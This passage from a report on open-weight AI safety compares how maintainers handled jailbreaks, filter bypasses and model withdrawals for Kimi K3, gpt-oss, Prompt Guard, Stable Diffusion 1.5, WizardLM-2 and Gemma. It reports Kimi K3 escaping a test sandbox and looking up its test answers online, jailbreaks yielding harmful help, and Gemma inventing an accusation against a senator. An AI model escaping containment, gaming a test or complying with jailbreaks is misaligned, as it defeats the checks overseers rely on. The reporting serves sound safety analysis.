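| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The filter blocked most harmless requests along with the unsafe ones. Without it, K3 refused fewer unsafe requests but was far more useful. The last two rows are harder to interpret because Agarwal also turned off K3's step-by-step reasoning on Together, and either change could have caused the difference. The audit's appendix also labels some results differently from its main text, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Even so, a company that tried K3 on Moonshot's service before deciding whether to download it would have been testing a noticeably different product from the downloadable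 version.

The July testers must also have used a hosted version, because the weights were not yet public. Whatever filter Moonshot had then did not stop the hacking tasks. Moonshot may have tightened the filter after the assessment, but has not announced doing so.

### Two questions to Moonshot in August

On 6 August, four days before publishing the audit, Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond and promised to add its reply word for word. In late August the audit still listed the response as pending.

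Also on 6 August, the American firm Frontier Security announced that K3 had escaped from an AISI-developed sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that gave K3 access to the internet. K3 did not try to hack into anything after escaping, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026), but the answers to its test were freely available online. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

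The sandbox's owner had the more urgent repair to make, because Frontier Security expected other capable models to find the same way out. Moonshot still bore some responsibility, since its model had left a test environment and looked up the answers. Constantin (2026) mentioned the escape again in October, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, but included no explanation from the company.

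K3's users therefore had no statement from Moonshot about any of the three reports, and couldn't tell whether it disputed them, was working on them or had not read them. This silence isn't enough to show that Moonshot ignores safety reports. Four days is short notice for an audit, reporters often work to deadlines of a few hours, and neither question was about the July finding.

### The data Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro

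Moonshot's next public step was to launch a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own service on 23 October (24 October in Beijing). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

This time Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. It kept the general coding material.

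Removing an ability from a model differs from training it to refuse, because a jailbreak can get past a refusal to knowledge the model still has. If the model never learned to write exploits, a jailbreak can get it to try but can't give it the skill. Further training can undo either measure, but restoring a missing skill should take more work than removing refusals, because the attacker has to find suitable examples and train the model on them.

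The drawback of removing a model's ability to find vulnerabilities is that the model can no longer help anyone find them, including companies checking their own software. A model that keeps the ability can in principle help those companies and still refuse to help someone attack a stranger's software.

Hacking is also hard to separate from programming, because the same understanding of code helps someone fix a bug or exploit it. Moonshot's removal was also partial because it covered only mid-training, an intermediate stage, and reinforcement learning, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both come after the first and largest round of training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in that round. It may therefore resist hostile fine-tuning less well than a model never trained on the material.

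### How much hacking ability the removal took away

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test. According to Maier, it uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin gives Moonshot's scores for four models.

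| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over K3. This made the model less dangerous, but it was still considerably more dangerous than K3, solving more than twice as many tasks.

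Even the 9.5-point difference may not be real. All four scores exactly match solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. The test may have more tasks than that, but if it had 21, the removal changed the result by only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

Moonshot's test also seems easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks but on a third of Moonshot's. K3.1 Pro's 81% score therefore doesn't show that it can break into four out of five programs, or that it has overtaken the American models, which managed about half of ExploitBench.

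Moonshot said it aimed only to ensure that its open weights did not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard K3 was acceptable in July, since it was far behind the leading models. The limit also rises whenever a closed model improves. The same level of ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model, because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy for misuse.

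Moonshot argues, however, that open models help defenders, especially those responsible for old software that rarely gets a security review. The point is reasonable, and it may be why the company didn't try to remove more. Maier also credits Moonshot for publishing the comparison, because developers rarely report how a model would have performed without a safety measure.

### Whether the July assessment caused the change

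According to Maier, Moonshot said it removed the data because its model's hacking ability kept rising as training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The removal came after the British and American finding, but AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier all describe the company's reasons, and none of them reports that it credited outside testers.

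Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to train K3. A week before the launch of K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal probably came too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model, but it may have affected how the company presented it.

The removal also doesn't match the July finding very well. The testers had reported that K3's safeguards let it attempt attacks, and the most direct response would have been to make the model refuse more of them. Moonshot instead made its successor somewhat worse at carrying them out. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the exploits in Moonshot's own test, so it must have attempted at least that many. Unless Moonshot turned off some safeguard for the test, the July finding appears to apply to K3.1 Pro as well.

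The assessment may still have prompted Moonshot to measure hacking ability more closely, or strengthened the case of employees who already wanted to limit it. Only Moonshot could confirm this.

### FAR.AI's test of the successor

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI on 9 November, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a jailbreak that used the same short text every time, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The jailbreak worked in every area tested. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had shown almost the same pattern in May. Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to FAR.AI.

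A standard test with a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who looks for new ones. Agarwal had run StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts, on the original K3. It scored 0.048 on a scale where lower is safer, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. V4-Pro had the best score of the four models in the audit, 0.032, although FAR.AI had already jailbroken it almost every time.

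Filtering a model's training data limits what it can do, while refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, so a model can have filtered data and still have weak refusals. FAR.AI's 99.4% figure measures how often the model gave harmful help. It doesn't measure how much that help would improve an attack, which depends on the model's knowledge.

K3.1 Pro has slightly reduced hacking skills, but Moonshot announced no removal of chemistry or biology knowledge, so a successful jailbreak probably gives access to everything the model knows about those two subjects. Agarwal found that K3 answered 88.9% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o. K3.1 Pro started from K3 and has presumably kept most of that knowledge. Refusals are the main safeguard in the weights for chemistry and biology, and FAR.AI's attack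 got past them.

### What happened to the original weights

Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro as a separate model with its own Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and its own licence, so people using K3 had to find the new model and choose to switch. There is no report that Moonshot withdrew the original. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, was still on Dell's model hub in late August, a month after the assessment.

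Few people can run K3 at home because its parameters take up well over a terabyte even when compressed. Most users therefore rely on a hosting company, and whether K3 refuses a request depends partly on which company they choose.

By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at writing exploits, so attackers who want to write them have a reason to switch. A company that switches expecting a safer model gets one that is far better at hacking and that a few lines of text can jailbreak. This is nearly the opposite of maintainers' usual worry, which is that attackers will keep an old checkpoint because the new one is safer.

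## gpt-oss and Prompt Guard: answering flaws with separate filter models

The jailbreaks of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models mattered because refusals were the main barrier between misusers and the models' information about weapons or hacking. Before releasing its own open-weight models, OpenAI tried to establish that they would be tolerably safe without any refusals. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, it had postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns.

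OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that developers will sometimes need to add their own safeguards to match those on OpenAI's hosted service.

### Testing the model with its refusals removed

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. Before this, maintainers had usually judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

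The team first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities. The team then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology version practised using a web browser, studied data from experts and learned to find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

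OpenAI's safety policy sets a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. A model reaches it in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The team compared its retrained models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that threshold.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It answered written questions about biological threats well, but human experts were better at finding errors in protocols. The version trained for hacking also scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking training made little difference, mostly because the model failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

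Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The team concluded that the release would add at most slightly to the biological abilities available to the public.

A later jailbreak of gpt-oss is much easier to tolerate because OpenAI had already tested a version that complied with almost everything and had extra training in dangerous subjects. If that version was acceptable, a jailbroken one should be too, at least for the dangers OpenAI tested. The company could not have used this argument for ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product whose safeguards had to work because OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology.

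### The limits of the worst-case test

The argument covers only severe harm from biology and hacking. A jailbreak can still cause everyday harms, such as a homework assistant giving a pupil advice on self-harm.

The comparison with other open-weight models also has a weakness that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If every maintainer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable while the total risk grows. OpenAI's own comparison shifted in this way during the test. R1-0528 was the main open-weight rival at first, and adding Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out made gpt-oss look less exceptional.

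OpenAI may not have found how dangerous gpt-oss could become, since it didn't try putting back the hazardous material filtered out of the original training data. But it used its best training methods on gpt-oss and didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Open-weight models have also improved so much since August 2025 that gpt-oss probably adds much less to the public's dangerous abilities now than it did then.

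Three outside parties reviewed the method: the non-profits METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 and reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent.

METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI did not share or explain its internal thresholds for High biological capability, which it told METR it had set in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 but can't check whether o3 was safely below the High threshold. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

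### A jailbreak on the first day and a contest

Within hours of the release, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced on social media that they had got past the models' refusals. Such announcements don't give a success rate, but the claim is easy to believe because researchers have jailbroken other open-weight models with few resources.

OpenAI had already announced a contest for finding new safety problems, with a $500,000 prize fund, in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The contest covered only gpt-oss-20b and ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine gives its dates as 5 to 26 August, with a workshop on 7 October. The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Holistic AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, was one of ten winning teams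 and received $50,000.

The contest gave entrants a place to send findings, a deadline, and a panel of expert judges from OpenAI and other leading laboratories. This spared them the usual difficulty of finding someone at the company who would read a report. It also gave recognition to people who found jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes from CVE numbering.

OpenAI had promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the confirmed findings, for other developers to use. It does not appear to have published either, although it may have posted something on Kaggle that few people noticed. Some teams published their own entries there, so at least part of what they found is public, but a developer who wants to test a product against all the confirmed flaws would still have to collect them one by one.

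ndurner, a participant, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that fifteen teams presented their work at the workshop, and mentions no change to the model. One of the jailbreaks presented there also worked on o4-mini. Because OpenAI offered o4-mini only as a hosted service, it could fix that model for every customer, so it may have got more practical use from the contest than the people running gpt-oss did.

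### No sign of a revised checkpoint

Hugging Face keeps a public history of changes to each model's files. In December 2025, the history of the folder with the original *gpt-oss-20b* weights had one entry, the first upload four months earlier. OpenAI had therefore not replaced those weights after the first-day jailbreak or the contest. An earlier copy of the repository on Hugging Face lists updates to the licence and documentation, so OpenAI did edit other files.

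That history covers only one folder in the smaller model's repository. The repository also holds the weights in other formats, and gpt-oss-120b has its own repository. There is no report that OpenAI revised any of these other weights, and it would have been odd to fix one copy of a model and leave the original in the same repository unchanged.

The simplest option for developers who couldn't wait for new weights was to write stricter standing instructions for the model. But OpenAI had warned in the model card on the day of release that this might work less well than usual, because both gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI did not know why. Developers could also fine-tune the models to resist any jailbreaks they encountered, as OpenAI pointed out, but few small companies have the staff to do it.

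### The gpt-oss-safeguard models

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI made them by further training the gpt-oss models to label content. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model works out whether the text breaks the policy.

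A developer can use gpt-oss-safeguard as a companion filter that checks each user's message before it reaches the chatbot, each answer before the user sees it, or both. Many older filters learn a fixed set of forbidden categories during training, so changing the categories means retraining the filter. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can rewrite the policy instead. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developer could add a rule against it within a few hours, though someone would still need to check that the model applied the rule correctly.

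OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a hard internal test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same content and got credit only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped. OpenAI's internal filter scored 52.2%, which suggests that people who download a filter get a somewhat weaker one than OpenAI's own customers do.

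These models are the closest thing to a downloadable fix for gpt-oss that OpenAI released in the months after the contest. OpenAI did not present them as a fix for jailbreaks, and they can screen text for any model.

### Cisco's tests of all four models

In 2026 Cisco attacked the two original models and the two safeguard models. It used both single messages and longer conversations in which the attacker could adjust each message to the model's last answer.

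| Model | Attack success rate, single message | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco describes the safeguard models' security benefit as inconsistent. That understates the problem, because each safeguard model did worse overall than the ordinary model of the same size on both kinds of attack. OpenAI's additional training seems to have made the models better at classifying text but more vulnerable to attacks in conversation.

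These figures are weak evidence of how well gpt-oss-safeguard works as a filter, because Cisco tested the safeguard models as chatbots. Cisco acknowledges that OpenAI advises against this use, but argues that anyone can download the models and use them in a chatbot anyway. A developer choosing a filter, however, needs to know how many attacks would get past gpt-oss and the filter together. If 61% of attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b alone and a filter caught nine out of ten of those, about 6% would get through, however badly the filter performed as a chatbot.

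The real figure could be much worse than that if the two models tend to fail on the same attacks. This is a reasonable worry when one is derived from the other, and Cisco's test can't show whether they share these failures.

### How eight open-weight models compared

Cisco had found the same weakness to long conversations in other companies' models. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models in November 2025. They sent each model 1,024 single messages from Cisco's private collection. To test conversations, they defined 96 harmful goals and had an attacking model pursue each with five strategies, usually over five to ten turns.

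| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Every model did worse in conversations than on single messages, and most did far worse. A customer who tested Phi-4 with single messages would have seen it fail about one time in 16, but an attacker could succeed more than half the time over a longer conversation. OpenAI's own jailbreak test had given gpt-oss-20b scores between 0.960 and 0.982, where 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues consider these scores roughly consistent with their single-message result, but the scores were a poor guide to how the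 model would do in longer conversations.

The ranking is less reliable than the general pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both ran the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn that its judgements may include both false positives and false negatives. They attribute much of the difference between models to how much each company prioritised safety. Gemma's low score could simply reflect its size, since a model with only about a billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as harmful.

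gpt-oss-20b also appears in both of Cisco's studies, with a conversation success rate of 39.66% in the first and 79.59% in the second. OpenAI had not replaced the original weights in between, as far as anyone can tell, so Cisco's method of testing probably changed. Anyone who compared a 2025 score for one model with a 2026 score for another could easily get their order wrong.

Cisco ran the 2025 study with part of AI Defense, a security product it sells, and both publications recommend buying or adding such protection. FAR.AI and CAISI have also found open-weight models easy to jailbreak, so there is no need to doubt the main result. But Cisco's publications are much weaker evidence that filters solve the problem, because neither study tested a model with a filter in front of it.

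### Prompt Guard: a flaw in the filter

People can attack filter models too. In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a small open-weight model for detecting jailbreaks and hidden instructions before they reach a chatbot. Within days Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security firm Robust Intelligence, found that a trivial change to the text of an attack made Prompt Guard miss it. The firm said the change raised the attack success rate from less than 3% to nearly 100%.

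Priyanshu reported the bypass to Meta through the public page for its models on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and news reports at the time said Meta was working on a fix. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, about nine months after the original. The company changed how the filter processes text to make it resist this kind of manipulation, tried to reduce false alarms, and added a smaller, faster version.

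This is closer to an ordinary software fix than anything in the DeepSeek or Kimi cases. Someone reported a specific flaw to the maintainer, and a new version addressed it. A company could install Prompt Guard 2 without changing its main model, so it didn't have to repeat any fine-tuning or check whether the chatbot still answered customers properly.

But Prompt Guard was itself a download, so its users still had to find and install the new version. In the nine months before that version came out, a company that relied on Prompt Guard and had not heard about the bypass may have been worse off than one with no filter, because it had reason to think it was protected.

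### When a filter is a good answer

A maintainer can build and release a filter much faster than it can retrain a large model, and a host that adds one protects all its customers at once. A filter can also be tuned to its setting, whereas refusals trained into a checkpoint have to suit every setting. A children's tutoring service might block nearly everything about weapons, while a chemistry publisher would want to allow most of it.

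A service that is too strict turns away harmless requests, as Moonshot's did when it refused 70% of them. Running a second model also adds expense. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a safeguard model of the same size needs about as much again. The smaller safeguard model needs roughly 16 gigabytes. Prompt Guard needs far less than either, but it only checks for attacks and cannot judge an answer against a detailed policy.

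Filters also do worse against people who study them. Chang and colleagues cite research by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. A host can limit this kind of probing by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but someone who has downloaded the filter can practise against it indefinitely, then use any successful attack on every service that runs the same filter.

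OpenAI's filters may have few users. longform.social's *Open Collaboration in Action* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard had over 40,000 downloads a month soon after its release, compared with more than three million for gpt-oss-120b alone. Downloads are a crude measure, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may use a different filter. But at a ratio of about 75 to one, many copies of gpt-oss probably run without OpenAI's filter.

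Some of those copies belong to people who want harmful answers and would never install a filter. To limit the harm they can do, OpenAI is relying on its judgement that the model isn't capable enough to do severe harm. Other copies belong to companies that put gpt-oss in a product without a filter, assuming its refusals would be enough. The worst-case test doesn't protect their customers, because it was about different dangers.

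## Stable Diffusion 1.5, WizardLM-2 and Gemma: what withdrawing a model achieves

A maintainer can withdraw a model instead of adding a filter. Microsoft did this with the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, and Runway with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that August. Google's removal of Gemma from one of its websites in autumn 2025 looked similar but was much more limited.

### Abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data

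Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes pictures from written descriptions and is small enough to run on a good home computer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), the New York company Runway created it, while Stability AI paid for the computing power and released the later versions. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion image links and captions published by the non-profit LAION. Anyone training a model on the list has to download the pictures from the original websites.

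By 2023 people were using open image generators to make sexual images of children. Fortune (2023) reports that anti-abuse researchers had thought some of these tools made such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked whether the training data also contained real child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

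Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse. The group checked suspected images without looking at them, mainly by using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel also searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches and ran automatic classifiers, which can find material missing from databases of known images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how the group reported matches to the American child protection centre NCMEC, while C3P, NCMEC's Canadian counterpart, confirmed them where possible.

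404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The validated images account for about one in 5.8 million of the dataset's links. The finding was serious even if the images had little effect on the model, because each one records the abuse of a real child. But it doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's ability to produce such images.

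In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the child safety organisation Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" for two reasons. Its training data contained abuse material, and the model had learned from both sexual images of adults and harmless images of children, the combination researchers had suspected earlier. Retraining the model without the 1,008 images would therefore have dealt with only the first problem.

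Thiel's report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The recommendation covered the models as well as the dataset, but LAION withdrew the dataset more than eight months before Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### LAION's takedown and cleaned dataset

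LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) called the takedown temporary and said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to find illegal links.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. Stanford reported the links to the child protection centres, which could try to get the pictures removed from the web. LAION could not remove the pictures, but with earlier notice it could have stopped distributing the links sooner.

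On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation and C3P had supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel about 3,000 more. LAION (2024) matched them against fingerprints it already held for the dataset, so its staff didn't have to open any suspected links. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and estimated that most of the others were already dead.

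LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material, but the limit covers only material that these organisations knew about in July 2024. Thiel's classifiers had found images that were not in the databases, and outside organisations then verified them, so other images may remain unidentified.

LAION also removed far more than the matches. Its "research" version omits about 65 million entries that had suspicious keywords in their text and that LAION's automatic scoring rated as very likely unsafe. Its "research-safe" version omits 176 million entries, including most of the sexual content. This partly addresses Thorn's second concern, because the training data for a model built on the "research-safe" version would include much less adult pornography.

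People who had kept the old dataset could clean their own copies, much as they would patch software. LAION advised them to compare their list with the new one and delete every entry that the new list lacked. Publishing the new list does not give anyone a directory of abuse images, because the missing entries include millions of harmless links as well as the illegal ones.

There was no equivalent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because deleting a link from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on the picture. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had used filtered data for its later models.

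### Runway's deletion of the model

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, just over eight months after the Stanford report. The next day it called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It does not appear to have given any other reason.

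David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Critics had also been questioning the companies involved, and their article in IEEE Spectrum described the removal as "seemingly" a response to their questions. LAION published its cleaned dataset the day after the removal. None of this establishes why Runway removed the model, since the company may already have planned to delete it.

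The critics had also asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate child abuse material and encouraged people to use a version called Safe Stable Diffusion. After the model disappeared, Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred the critics to Runway.

Civitai, another website for sharing image models, kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. It told the critics that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By then the Stanford report had been public for eight months, and Civitai had signed a set of child safety principles that April.

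### WizardLM-2 and the missed toxicity test

Nobody had reported a flaw in WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released the model on 15 April 2024. Its largest version was derived from Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The researchers rated this version only slightly behind a version of GPT-4.

Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post dated 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which it said Microsoft's release process required. The team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new procedure. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication and tested whether it could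 do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content.

The team wrote that it was completing the test quickly. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a result or put the official model back. The company declined to comment to 404 Media.

Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 during those few hours and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. One copy is on Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers, where emsi's *WizardLM 2* labels it as the original version of 15 April.

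The hosting company OctoAI began offering WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it came out. When Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept it available as "experimental" and ran its own toxicity test. This was better than ignoring the withdrawal, and OctoAI could do it because Microsoft's team had said which check was missing.

### Gemma's removal from one website

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Until autumn 2025, people could also use it through AI Studio, a Google website where developers try out models. That autumn, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her.

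According to the letter, as reported in BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Gemma made up a story when asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape. The story was about a state senate campaign in 1987, 11 years before Blackburn's actual campaign. The links the model supplied as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles. The question was ordinary, so there was no jailbreak to block.

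Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within hours of Blackburn publishing the letter. It announced the removal late that Friday and was vague about the reason, according to an Ars Technica report carried in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Android Authority reports that Google said it had not meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions, and that developers could still use the model through an API. There is no report that Google withdrew the downloadable weights.

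Google later replied to Senator Marsha Blackburn. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Google argued that the false statements were "hallucinations" of a type found in all large language models, and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. Blackburn rejected both points. This summary of Google's letter comes from an opponent, but it is consistent with what Google did.

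Google's action makes sense if the danger was that the public would mistake a developers' tool for a reliable source. Removing Gemma from the website where that could most easily happen would prevent some of these mistakes. But the removal did not make Gemma more truthful, and a public chatbot built on it could still produce the same invented story.

### How the three withdrawals differed

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | WizardLM-2 | Gemma |
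|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Child abuse images in the training data | Microsoft's team had skipped a required test | Invented accusations against a senator |
| Time to action | Just over eight months after the Stanford report | Hours after release | Hours after Blackburn published the letter |
| Maintainer's reason | Planned deprecation of unmaintained models | Missed toxicity testing | Not meant for consumers' factual questions |
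| What the maintainer removed | Its model repository on Hugging Face | The official files on GitHub and Hugging Face | Access through AI Studio |
| What stayed available | Existing copies, re-uploads, derivatives and hosted versions | Existing copies, re-uploads and hosted versions | Google's API and, apparently, the weights |

Maintainers responded fastest when they had the least to lose or the most obvious embarrassment to end. Microsoft's team could expect to restore WizardLM-2 after a routine test, and Google closed one way of accessing Gemma but kept offering the model elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most serious problem of the three and was the slowest to be withdrawn. By August 2024, a lot of other software depended on it.

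Only Microsoft's team gave a reason from which people with a copy could work out what to check. Runway said the model was old. Google's explanation was useful to people who had been asking Gemma for facts, but it described a misunderstanding by users more than a fault in the model.

### Two more Microsoft models in 2026

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image generator, on 22 July 2026. Microsoft's *Mage* page says the model is intended for research, not for use in products. The model carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share the files. The official page for one version, Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still up on 28 July, but Microsoft removed the models from Hugging Face around the end of the month.

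A user, M-vdBerg, had already saved a copy and re-uploaded it on the page *Mage-Flow*, with a notice that the original was gone and that Microsoft did not endorse the new page. Microsoft also removed an earlier image model, Lens-Turbo, which it had released under the same licence, as The Decoder reported. According to its *Lens-Turbo* page, SceneWorks reassembled that model from parts that were still public, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Lens-Turbo uses to interpret written descriptions.

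Microsoft does not appear to have explained either removal. It may have found a safety problem, had a legal or commercial reason, or planned to release a corrected version. These cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly copies appear than of how companies respond to flaws. Without an explanation, people who have the model also cannot tell whether they should stop using it.

M-vdBerg says the re-uploaded files are identical to Microsoft's and provides hashes. But the official page is gone, so newcomers can't compare the files with Microsoft's own and have to trust M-vdBerg or find someone else who kept a copy. M-vdBerg's page still has a placeholder where the exact Microsoft version should be listed.

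### Whether copies make withdrawal pointless

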